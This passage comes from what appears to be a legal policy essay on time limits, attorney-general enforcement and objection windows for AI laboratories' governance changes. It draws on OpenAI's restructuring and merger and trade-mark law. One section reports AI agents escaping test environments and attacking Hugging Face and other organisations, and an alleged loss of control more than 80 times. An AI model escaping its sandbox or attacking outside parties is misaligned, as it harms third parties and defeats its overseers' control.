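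A simple calculation shows that both sides have a point. Suppose a venture has a one-in-ten chance of success, and a claimant who sues will win $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Suing costs $2 million. Suing immediately loses $1 million on average (10 per cent of $10 million, minus $2 million), while waiting until the result is known gains $800,000 on average (10 per cent of $8 million). Waiting therefore avoids nine pointless lawsuits out of ten, but it also lets the claimant share in a success while the investors who paid for the venture bear all the losses.

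Losing older profits is a real penalty for waiting to sue when a film earns steady income. It matters much less in a dispute over ownership of an AI company, whose shares may be worth little for years and then a great deal. A claimant who wants the money to go back to the charity has less to gain from waiting to see whether the shares rise, although a competitor might still prefer to sue after the company has become a threat.

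Separate clocks with a discovery rule are probably the best compromise for claims about drift. They let a stakeholder tolerate a doubtful first step without giving up the right to challenge a worse one later, and they eventually protect steps that the project took openly. Claims about money can also have a final cut-off, but five years looks short when a laboratory controls most of the information. In the invented example, a ten-year cut-off would have kept the secret transfer open to challenge. The compromise still leaves older steps in place, so even if the donor stopped the exclusive sale, the laboratory would not have to start publishing again.

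Judges can also account for delay when they choose a remedy. Ginsburg discussed a case in which the owners of an architectural design knew about a housing development before building began but did nothing to stop it until more than 168 homes had been built and families lived in 109 of them. An appeals court let the owners seek damages but would not order the homes destroyed.

Defendants can also go to court first. After Petrella's lawyer wrote to MGM in 1998, the studio could have asked a court to declare who owned the rights before it invested millions of dollars in a new edition of the film. A laboratory that receives a founder's complaint could likewise seek a declaration before it signs with investors.

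## What public authorities can do when private challengers are too late

An expired limitation period bars only the person who held the claim. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, but its finding did not cover claims by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and had not sued. Public authorities often have longer than private people to bring a claim, and for centuries the Crown had almost no deadlines.

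### Why time did not run against the king

Lawyers still call the old rule *nullum tempus occurrit regi*, or "no time runs against the king". The traditional argument was that a king busy with public affairs should not lose his rights because his officials were careless. But the rule could be hard on his subjects. In 1767 the British Treasury leased Inglewood Forest, in the north of England, to a politician named Sir James Lowther, although the Duke of Portland's family had held it for about seventy years. After an outcry, Parliament passed an Act in 1769 that stopped the Crown from reclaiming land after sixty years, the same time limit the government had in the Bombay case.

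American courts kept the rule even though the country had no king, and they found a better reason for it. Justice Joseph Story explained in 1821 that the public should not lose its rights and property through the negligence of public officers. That argument is particularly strong for charities, because an attorney general who misses a deadline lets down people who could not have sued for themselves. But it does not address the harm to defendants, who lose witnesses and documents over time just as they would in a private suit.

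Legislators have since greatly narrowed the exemption. Since 1966 the US government has generally had six years to sue over a contract and three years for most other civil wrongs. California applies many of its ordinary limitation periods to the state itself. Laches can also apply to governments, as it did to the states that sued Meta.

### No extra time for a regulator that finds out late

In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused to let the discovery rule postpone a regulator's deadline for seeking civil penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, alleged that Marc Gabelli, a fund manager, and his colleague Bruce Alpert had secretly let one investor profit from rapid trading at the expense of the fund's other investors. The trading ended in August 2002. The SEC said it found out in late 2003, and it sued in April 2008.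 It had five years to sue, so it was about eight months late if that period began with the last trade, but in time if it began with the discovery.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous court, held that the limitations period began when the conduct occurred. He reasoned that the discovery rule protects victims who have no reason to suspect fraud, whereas the SEC's job is to look for it. The agency can demand records, compel testimony and pay informants. Penalties are also meant to punish wrongdoers rather than compensate victims for their losses. Roberts added that judges would struggle to decide when an agency with hundreds of employees "knew" something.

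The court decided only how the five-year limit applied to penalties, not to injunctions or orders to surrender profits. Congress later gave the SEC ten years to seek an injunction or to recover the profits of deliberate fraud. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to be able to punish wrongs it discovers late should likewise write that power into the law, because judges may not add it themselves.

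### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

For a long time only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The people a charity serves are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to sue, so an attorney general acts for them. If any member of the public could sue, charities would spend much of their money on lawyers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries, whom Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents, as "all of humanity".

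The California Supreme Court let a charity's trustees share this job with the attorney general in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). Most of the trustees of a college that trained osteopaths wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. A minority sued to stop them, and the majority replied that only the attorney general could bring such a case. The court disagreed. Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that an attorney general may not know what is going on inside a charity and has too many other duties to supervise each one closely. He added that trustees do know, and that there are so few of them that letting them sue creates little risk of harassment. The minority won the right to a hearing, but the college became a conventional medical school anyway and is now part of the University of California, Irvine.

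Traynor mentioned donors only in passing, so Gonzalez Rogers needed more recent authority when she ruled on Musk's position in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a foundation had paid for a professorship at UCLA's medical school. The court allowed the foundation to sue over the university's alleged failure to appoint anyone qualified. She also relied on the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law. Under its 1959 edition, the creator of a charitable trust had no right to enforce it, but under the 2012 edition the creator does.

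OpenAI argued that California courts had never adopted that change. It also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money by donating through an intermediary, citing *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor unsuccessfully challenged the fees on his donor-advised fund. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts routinely follow the newer edition, and that Musk's complaint about how his chosen charity had used his money had little to do with a fund's fees.

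She was probably right about *Pinkert*, but OpenAI's other argument is reasonable, because the *Restatement* is not legislation and Traynor's remark about donors was not necessary to his decision. If an appeals court agreed with OpenAI, a donor who sued on time could still lose, and enforcement would fall mainly to OpenAI's own directors and the attorneys general.

### How long the attorneys general have

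Under section 12596 of California's Government Code, the state's attorney general has ten years after a claim accrues to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property, compared with the three years Musk had. OpenAI moved its staff and most of its intellectual property out of the non-profit after creating its for-profit arm in March 2019. If that was a breach, a donor who knew about it then would have had until 2022 to sue, while the attorney general could sue until 2029.

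Delaware's Court of Chancery usually treats three years as a guide to when a claim for breach of duty is too old, but it is unclear how strictly the court would apply that guide to an attorney general acting for a charity's beneficiaries.

A private challenger cannot use the longer deadline without the attorney general's help. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join his lawsuit, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how the suit served the public interest and thought Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. That suspicion was reasonable, since Musk had led an unsolicited bid for those assets two months earlier, but Bonta could have brought a separate case even if he distrusted Musk.

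### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

The two attorneys general negotiated instead. OpenAI had first planned to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to advise her. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general secured this agreement before the restructuring, when the plan was still relatively easy to change.

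The terms are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and in Delaware's announcement the next day:

| | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The non-profit's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares | The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
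| Advance notice | 21 days in writing before the non-profit consents to certain changes | Notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", with no number of days |
| Monitoring | Senior company staff available to meet every quarter, and a committee of the non-profit's board twice a year; a public report every year | None listed in the announcement |
| The attorney general's position | No objection, on conditions, with all rights reserved | No objection, with no reservation of rights listed in the announcement |

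The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

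The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the non-profit's expense.

The list omits stock-market listings and the closure of a safety team. OpenAI must report material changes to the safety committee's authority in advance, but the memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance. The non-profit's directors can give up the special shares its control depends on, although that would presumably count as a change of control and require notice. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, but the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms.

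### What critics and OpenAI made of the deal

California Attorney General Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In May of that year, OpenAI (2025) had told his office that the plan would give the non-profit lasting funds that grew with the company's profits, and could make it one of the best-resourced non-profits in history.

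Critics worry less about the non-profit's income than about whether it will ever overrule the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, reported after a year that nine of the non-profit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The two exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment in September 2026 met a requirement in the agreement about six weeks before the deadline.

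Sharing nine of eleven directors is a serious weakness, since those nine would have to vote against a plan they may have approved in another meeting. OpenAI could fairly answer that both attorneys general knew about the overlap and accepted it.

EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of California civic groups, wrote to Bonta on 6 May, during the Musk trial. It said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from him, and asked him to revisit the agreement and order an independent valuation of the non-profit's assets. According to The Sacramento Bee (2026), it wrote again after the verdict, asking him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip-maker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* says Altman, Brockman and another director held shares in Cerebras. Neither Bonta nor Jennings is reported to have reopened the 2025 agreements.

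### Whether "no objection" becomes acquiescence

Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI that they would not object to its restructuring, and OpenAI then completed it. A private person who gave that assurance and sued later would probably face a defence of estoppel.

Judges are more reluctant to hold governments than private parties to their past conduct, because the public would suffer for an official's mistake. But they sometimes do. In 1970 the California Supreme Court stopped the state from claiming coastal land in Long Beach on which thousands of people had built or bought homes, because public authorities had long treated it as private. Judges weigh the injustice to people who relied on the government's conduct against the harm to the public, so a state that waits while that reliance grows can lose.

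A reservation of rights makes it unreasonable for the other party to rely on a supposed waiver. OpenAI signed a document in which Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so it can hardly claim to have believed that he gave up his general powers. His promise not to object also depended on conditions, including that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Bonta recorded that he knew of nothing that contradicted what OpenAI had told him, which protects him from a charge of acquiescence because acquiescence requires knowledge.

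The reservation still can't cancel the promise. A judge would probably read them together and conclude that Bonta gave up his objection to this one restructuring, provided the conditions held, and kept his powers over everything OpenAI does afterwards. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, so he could not withdraw just because he later decided the deal was bad. He would need evidence that a condition had failed, which is why it matters whether EyesOnOpenAI is right about the withheld facts.

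The coalition's letters may also make any delay count against Bonta, because he has known about the allegations since May 2026. If he does nothing while OpenAI sells shares to the public, the new shareholders will have a strong argument that it is too late to change the structure. The FTC also reserved its right to act when it closed its Instagram review in 2012, but the market still changed before the agency sued. Bonta could reduce the risk by asking OpenAI for the documents now, or by explaining publicly why he does not need them.

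### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California and Delaware have both taken action against OpenAI since the verdict, but over a different matter. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

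California sued the non-profit and the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

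Bonta is relying on unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than charity law, so he does not have to challenge the restructuring he agreed not to oppose. A judge could order safer testing without deciding whether OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose. Time is also no obstacle, because California allows four years for unfair competition claims, and under its Civil Code no lapse of time can legalise a public nuisance that actually obstructs a public right.

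The size of the penalties would depend on how a judge counted violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If the judge counted 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the judge counted a million customers whom OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The non-profit would pay its share out of charitable funds, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would serve the public better than a large fine on the charity.

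The complaint also casts some doubt on Roberts's assumption in *Gabelli* that a regulator with legal powers can find out what it needs to know. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoena power may need a discovery rule.

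### The European Commission's powers and their limits

The European Commission can act without going to court first. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order providers to fix, restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

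The AI Act's article on these fines sets no limitation period and leaves the procedure to separate implementing rules. The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against large online platforms, gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of a continuing infringement. Each step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten if no court case intervenes. Similar rules would work well for AI laboratories, because a provider could not escape a fine by prolonging an investigation but would eventually know whether it would be fined. The EU's highest court held in 1972 that, even without a fixed limit, legal certainty prevents the Commission from delaying a fine indefinitely, a principle that resembles laches.

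The Commission may soon use its new powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, because Anthropic's Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

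Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment.

The Commission may also have difficulty imposing fines because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before it gained the power to do so. The duty to assess and reduce serious risks had applied to new models since August 2025, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that predates its powers. That argument would be weaker if the Commission could show that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August, or if it only ordered the companies to correct them.

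## How to set a period for objections

OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before its non-profit consents to certain changes. Anyone who designs an objection period has to choose its length and decide what the notice must contain, what starts the period, who may object, whether the project has to wait, what silence means and what can reopen the matter. Legislators settled these questions long ago for mergers, patents and trade marks, and governments have settled them for some joint decisions.

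### Six working models

Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then wait, according to the FTC's website. In Europe, they wait for the Commission under the merger regulation of the European Union (2004). The European Patent Office's *European Patent Convention* lets anyone oppose a new patent. Under the trade mark regulation of the European Union (2025), an owner who knowingly tolerates a later mark for too long can no longer challenge it. The United Nations and NATO sometimes use a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a government objects before a deadline.

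| Model | Who may object | Period | Standstill | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | The federal antitrust agencies | 30 days, and typically 30 more after the companies supply any further information an agency demands | Yes | The companies may merge |
| EU merger review | The European Commission | 25 to 35 working days, then 90 to 125 more if it has serious doubts | Yes | The law treats the merger as approved |
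| European patents | Anyone | Nine months from publication of the grant | No | The patent stands, but national courts can still hear challenges |
| EU trade marks | The owner of an earlier mark who knows about the later one | Five years in a row | No | The owner can no longer have the later mark declared invalid |
| UN General Assembly (2020) | Any member state | At least 72 hours | Yes | The Assembly adopts the proposal |
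| NATO | Any member government | Whatever the chair sets | Yes | NATO treats the proposal as approved |

The periods range from three days to five years. They are fairly short when a project has to wait for them to end. Even the longest EU merger review takes between seven and eight months, unless it is suspended. When objectors have longer, the owner of the patent or trade mark can keep using it in the meantime.

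### What the notice must contain and when the period starts

Under European merger law, the first review period of 25 working days begins only after the Commission has received complete information. The Commission can suspend the timetable later if one of the companies is responsible for a gap in the information. In one case on the legal database BAILII, the Commission asked a company in March 2006 to accept 20 more working days. The company refused. Two days later the Commission decided that information the company had supplied in January was at least partly incorrect, and suspended the timetable with effect from the previous 8 December. The risk of losing three months gives companies a good reason to provide correct information the first time.

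In July 2025, the EU's General Court took a similar view of notices to national authorities, which have 15 working days to ask the Commission to review a merger. According to Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR*, the period starts only when someone actively sends the authority enough relevant information, not when it merely hears about the deal. The same test would have helped Musk, who received a term sheet in 2018 but, as far as the judge could see, no details of how much OpenAI would move into its new company.

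A notice can be both short and complete. The United Nations' *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), written when the pandemic stopped the General Assembly from meeting, requires a letter giving the exact deadline for states to object. The letter must attach the draft, any accompanying procedural decision and whatever the Secretariat knows about the cost, and it must explain how states can record their positions. This would satisfy most of Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent. A laboratory could add the old wording of the rule it wants to change, so that readers can see the difference.

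Laboratories may reply that a full notice would reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Merger authorities handle this by keeping most of the file private. Under the EU regulation, as reproduced by Universidade Católica Portuguesa, the Commission publishes only the companies' names and countries, the kind of deal and the industries involved. ProPublica's *15 USC 18a(h)* lists premerger filings among the records that US agencies can withhold from freedom-of-information requests. This secrecy does little harm because a public authority has read the whole file and can object on behalf of people who have seen only the summary. It would do much more harm if nobody outside the laboratory had read the full notice.

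Strict notice rules can also lead parties to hold the real discussion in private. The first stage of an EU merger review is the same length for simple and difficult mergers, so the Commission does much of its work in talks before the formal notification (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, *Merger Control 2025*). A laboratory might likewise agree a change with its investors months before the official period for objections opens, and would be reluctant to reconsider once it does.

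Drift poses a different problem, because separate notices can make each small step look harmless. The EU merger regulation offers a partial solution. If a company buys parts of another in several deals within two years, the regulation treats them as one merger that took place on the date of the last deal. A laboratory could similarly list related earlier changes in each notice and let people object to the combined result. Two years would often be too short, though. OpenAI's main changes before its 2025 restructuring, for example, ran from 2019 to 2023.

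The start date also depends on how people are supposed to find out. The nine months for patents run from publication in an official bulletin. The publication date is easy to prove, but the rule is hard on anyone who doesn't read the bulletin. An opponent who misses the deadline cannot have the right to oppose restored, according to xepc.eu's *Time allowed for filing notice of opposition*. For trade marks, the five years run only while the earlier owner knows about both the use and the registration of the later mark, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Wake up and do something! Acquiescence explained*. This is fairer, but it can lead to arguments about who knew what. A laboratory could avoid most of these arguments by starting the period for donors and staff when it delivers a complete notice to them, and for everyone else on publication.

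### Competitors and tactical objections

A rival might use an objection window just to slow a laboratory down. Patent law accepts this risk and lets anyone object, including competitors. But opponents must pay a fee and, as WIPO's *Opposition systems* explains, state in writing how much of the patent they oppose, on what grounds, and with what facts and evidence. The permitted grounds are narrow. An opponent can argue, for example, that the invention was not new or that the patent does not explain it well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Three technically qualified examiners then decide whether to revoke the patent, keep it, or keep it in amended form.

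Under these rules the objector's motives hardly matter. A company may oppose a patent purely to hurt its owner, but if the invention was not new, the public still gains from the objection. Allowing such objections seems better than excluding competitors. Musk ran a competing company when he sued OpenAI, but he was also one of the few outsiders who knew what the founders had told each other in 2015.

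An AI laboratory could set equally narrow grounds for objections: that a change conflicts with the laboratory's charter, that the change removes a safeguard without an adequate replacement, or that the notice is misleading. A fee for objecting is harder to justify, because an amount trivial to a rival company could deter an employee.

Two other rules from trade mark law might help. Someone who applies to have a mark declared invalid because of one earlier right cannot apply again using another right they could have used the first time, which prevents people from holding objections in reserve. Someone who appeals a trade mark decision has two months to give notice of the appeal but four months to explain the reasons. A small donor who receives a complicated term sheet could benefit from the same arrangement, since it takes much less time to say that something looks wrong than to have a lawyer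 work out why.

### Hold-outs and lonely objectors

Under a silence procedure, a single government can stop a decision. At NATO, an objection normally sends the proposal back to a committee for more work (Atlantic Council, 2024). *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis, 2003) describes what can happen when governments will not compromise. In February 2003, the United States asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it. France, Germany and Belgium thought this meant accepting the case for war, and they objected in writing before the deadline. The question then moved to a NATO committee on which France had no seat. Germany dropped its opposition there, Belgium did not want to object alone, and the committee approved the planning.

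A veto lets a few members block everyone else, but it also encourages the others to look for a way around them. If each of a laboratory's donors could veto a change, the laboratory would soon find a reason to make the decision somewhere the donors had no veto.

The opposite problem arises when only one member disagrees. Greece was deeply uncomfortable about NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo but did not object, because it knew its allies wanted to act. Gallis notes that the silence procedure tends to succeed when a single government would have to send a formal letter of opposition, since that government may prefer silence to isolation. This is useful for diplomats, because Greece could let its allies go ahead without voting for a war. But an oversight body wants to hear the doubts that a lone objector would be embarrassed to raise. It could let people object in confidence to someone independent,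 who would publish the number of objections and the reasons for them.

An objection should make somebody reconsider the change, but the objector should not make the final decision. When a state objected under the General Assembly's silence procedure in 2020, the Assembly's president could send the draft back for consultation, and a revised draft would go through another round of at least 72 hours. The UN's instructions initially said that no vote was technically possible. *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote* (2020) allowed one if a member state requested it during or after the silence procedure, which reduced the power of a hold-out. In a laboratory, an independent panel could decide on objections by majority within a fixed time.

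### How long the period should last

Suppose that flaws in a laboratory's decisions take six months on average to notice, and that an unnoticed flaw has the same chance of being noticed each month. The time to notice a flaw then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of flaws noticed within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/6), where e is about 2.718. A one-month period for objections therefore gives people time to notice 15 per cent of flaws, three months 39 per cent, twelve months 86 per cent and twenty-four months 98 per cent.

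A long window, which these figures seem to support, delays good decisions as much as bad ones if no decision can take effect until the window closes. Suppose that each month of waiting causes a loss of 1 unit and that one decision in five has a serious flaw. The flaw causes no loss if someone catches it before the decision takes effect, a loss of 40 units if the laboratory has to undo the decision afterwards, and a loss of 100 if nobody ever corrects it. The table shows the average loss per decision, first with a clear notice and then with a vague one that raises the average time to spot a flaw from six months to two years.

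| Rule | Clear notice | Vague notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can object | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| One-month standstill, then final | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Seven-month standstill, then final | 13.2 | 21.9 |
| Twelve-month standstill, then final | 14.7 | 24.1 |
| No standstill, but anyone can reopen the decision until month 24 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| One-month standstill, and anyone can reopen the decision until month 24 | 8.0 | 13.1 |

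When the notice is clear, the last rule has the lowest average loss in the table. The laboratory always loses 1 unit by waiting a month. If the decision is flawed, there is a 15 per cent chance that someone catches the flaw in that month, an 83 per cent chance that the laboratory has to undo the decision later, and a 2 per cent chance that the flaw survives. The average loss from these outcomes is about 35 units per flawed decision, or 7 units averaged over all decisions. A standstill with no right to reopen works best at about seven months, but its average loss is still 13.2 units.

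Most of the benefit comes from the right to reopen the decision, since dropping the standstill raises the cost only from 8.0 to 8.2. A standstill matters much more when nobody can undo the decision. For example, a laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so a right to reopen the decision would help little. With the same figures, a seven-month standstill would then be best.

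A vague notice does more damage than a badly chosen period. It raises the loss under the combined rule from 8.0 to 13.1, and every standstill in the table then does more harm than good, because too few people find flaws during the wait. The laboratory would have to keep decisions open for eight years to catch 98 per cent of the flaws.

The example overstates the benefit of standstills, because some flaws appear only after a decision has taken effect. It also overstates the benefit of the right to reopen, because it assumes that undoing a decision costs the same in month 23 as in month 2, although it usually costs more once people have come to rely on the decision. The combined rule still costs less than the seven-month standstill until the average cost of undoing a decision reaches about 72 units.

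### What silence should mean

If the European Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. Other interested parties can still ask a court to annul the Commission's merger decisions, normally within two months and ten days, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). In the United States, the end of the waiting period only frees the companies to complete the deal. The FTC closed its review of the Instagram purchase in 2012 and still sued over it in 2020. The European rule gives companies more certainty and officials a stronger reason to meet deadlines, while the American rule does the public less harm when officials make a mistake.

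France has extended the European idea to ordinary administration. Under a law of November 2013, a public authority's failure to answer a request within two months generally counts as acceptance. The government can make exceptions by decree, for instance where automatic approval would conflict with the constitution or international agreements, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The exceptions were so numerous that the rule at first covered only about 1,200 of some 3,600 listed procedures. Parliament had adopted the law without first studying its likely effects. The Sénat committee report *la proposition de loi visant à mettre l’administration au service des usagers* (2021) found that the reform had brought more procedures under the rule but raised concerns about how easily people could understand the law.

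This evidence suggests that a general rule about official silence is hard to keep simple. It doesn't show whether French officials let through more bad applications than before, which is what an AI regulator would most want to know. But bad approvals can last. Unless the permit holder asks them to, French authorities can withdraw a building permit, including one obtained through official silence, only if it is illegal and only within three months.

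Treating silence as approval is much safer when little depends on the answer. Under the EU merger regulation, a member state counts as having agreed to certain requests to transfer a case if it doesn't respond within 15 working days, but its agreement affects only which authority examines the merger. For a change to an AI laboratory's safety rules, silence could reasonably mean that the laboratory may go ahead, but it should not count as a finding that the change is safe, particularly if the regulator has only a few people who could check.

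### What can reopen the matter

An objector who does nothing after a first complaint leaves everyone uncertain. In *HEITEC AG v HEITECH Promotion GmbH* (2022), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the German company Heitec had warned Heitech in April 2009 to stop using a similar name. Heitech offered an agreement letting both keep their names. Heitec faxed a claim to a court on 31 December 2012, but despite reminders it did not send the original documents until February 2014, and they did not match the fax. That court served the claim on Heitech on 23 May 2014, just over five years after Heitec had learned that Heitech was using its later trademark.

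The judges held that a warning letter does not stop the five years unless the owner follows it up, because otherwise an owner could keep a dispute open indefinitely by sending a new letter every five years or so. Even a claim filed in time may not count if the owner's carelessness delays it past the deadline. The judges left the German courts to decide whether that had happened with Heitec's claim.

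A laboratory could apply the same principle by giving objectors, say, 60 days after an unsatisfactory reply to take the matter to an independent panel. The laboratory would have to reply promptly, or it could use up the objector's time by staying silent.

The judges also held that an owner who is too late to challenge the later mark cannot claim damages for its use. This makes sense for two companies with similar names, but it would be a poor rule for a dangerous model. A time limit on penalties for past conduct should not also prevent the correction of future conduct.

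No time limit applies if the owner of the later mark acted in bad faith when applying for it. In November 2016, a Spanish company that sells meat under the mark 5J wrote to a rival about the marks 5Ms and 5Ps, threatening to act by February and March 2017. It did not act until November 2021. According to the European Commission's *CJEU confirms imprescriptibility of bad faith invalidity* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the company could still allege bad faith despite missing its own deadlines, but had to prove it.

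The merger regulation has a more practical test than bad faith. The Commission can revoke a clearance decision if it was based on incorrect information for which one of the companies was responsible, even if the mistake was honest. An AI laboratory's donors would find it much easier to show that a notice was wrong than that its author meant to deceive them.

A fixed period for objections does not automatically replace the courts' more flexible rules about delay. But in 2025 the Court of Justice decided that national judges could not add their own rules of this kind to EU trade mark law. A Finnish court had rejected a claim by Lunapark, the owner of the mark DRACULA, because Lunapark had waited too long to object to another company's use of the name. Bardehle Pagenberg's *Court of Justice of the European Union*, a law firm's commentary on the case, criticises the ruling for freeing trade mark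 owners from the ordinary duty to enforce their rights without undue delay.

A laboratory cannot bind judges in this way, so it should offer a tolling agreement to anyone who files an objection.

### Whether outsiders can object under current AI rules

The two-week period in the EU AI Act is a deadline for developers to notify the European Commission, not a period for objections. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must give notice within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for posing systemic risk, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must publish a list of these models.

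The two-week deadline applies to the developer. Article 52 does not require the developer to stop training or delay a release while the Commission considers the notice, and it gives donors, employees and members of the public no right to object. A developer whose model has been designated can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, and every six months after that, if the developer has new and detailed reasons. Outsiders who think the Commission has wrongly left a model off the list have no equivalent right. The requirement for new reasons is good, and it would work just as well for people who want to reopen a decision to exempt a model.

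OpenAI's agreement with California is closer to a real objection window, because it requires 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change. But the notice goes to Attorney General Bonta, and loosening a safety threshold is not among the changes that require it. Bonta reserved all his rights, so he would probably not lose them by letting the 21 days pass.

### A possible window for changes to safety rules

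Many of the changes that matter most to the public would be changes to a developer's safety framework, meaning its own rules for testing models and deciding which are too dangerous to release. Suppose a laboratory wants to drop a test that its framework requires before each release. The following procedure is a suggestion that combines parts of the existing models:

- The laboratory publishes the old and new wording, its reasons and a list of related changes over the past five years. It gives a regulator or an independent panel any details it cannot publish.
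- For 30 days after a complete notice, the old rule stays in force and anyone can object on the stated grounds, in confidence if they wish.
- The panel decides on serious objections within another 30 days, and the old rule applies until it does.
- If nobody objects, the new rule takes effect, but nobody gives up the right to report a danger.
- For two years, anyone with new evidence can ask the panel to reopen the decision. If the notice was materially wrong, the two years start again when the laboratory corrects it.

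The most serious objection to a sixty-day standstill is that it slows a laboratory down while competitors release new models every few months. The laboratory might also write a vaguer framework so that it seldom has to amend it. Limiting the standstill to changes that weaken a safeguard would help. A laboratory should be able to add a test or withdraw a model on the day it decides to.

Some changes that weaken a safeguard may be urgent, for example if a test turns out to expose dangerous information. In urgent cases, merger law lets the Commission exempt companies from the standstill after weighing the harm that waiting would cause them or others against the threat to competition, and the Commission can attach conditions. A laboratory's panel could have the same power, but the laboratory itself should not. Each exemption would expire after 30 days unless the panel renewed it.

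The procedure would still miss flaws that only people inside the laboratory could see and that none of them dared to mention, so it would also need regular reviews that take place whether or not anyone objects.

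## How to schedule reviews that do not depend on objections

A decision stays in force after an objection window if nobody objects, and after a review point if the reviewer does nothing. Under a sunset clause, the permission expires unless someone renews it.

Suppose a laboratory's board has nine directors. Four want to keep its models private, and five have doubts they would rather not voice. If the permission to keep the models private has no end date, it continues. If it lapses unless five directors vote to renew it, the doubters can end it by abstaining, which takes much less courage than objecting openly.

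### Dates, events and stages

| What starts the review | Example | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
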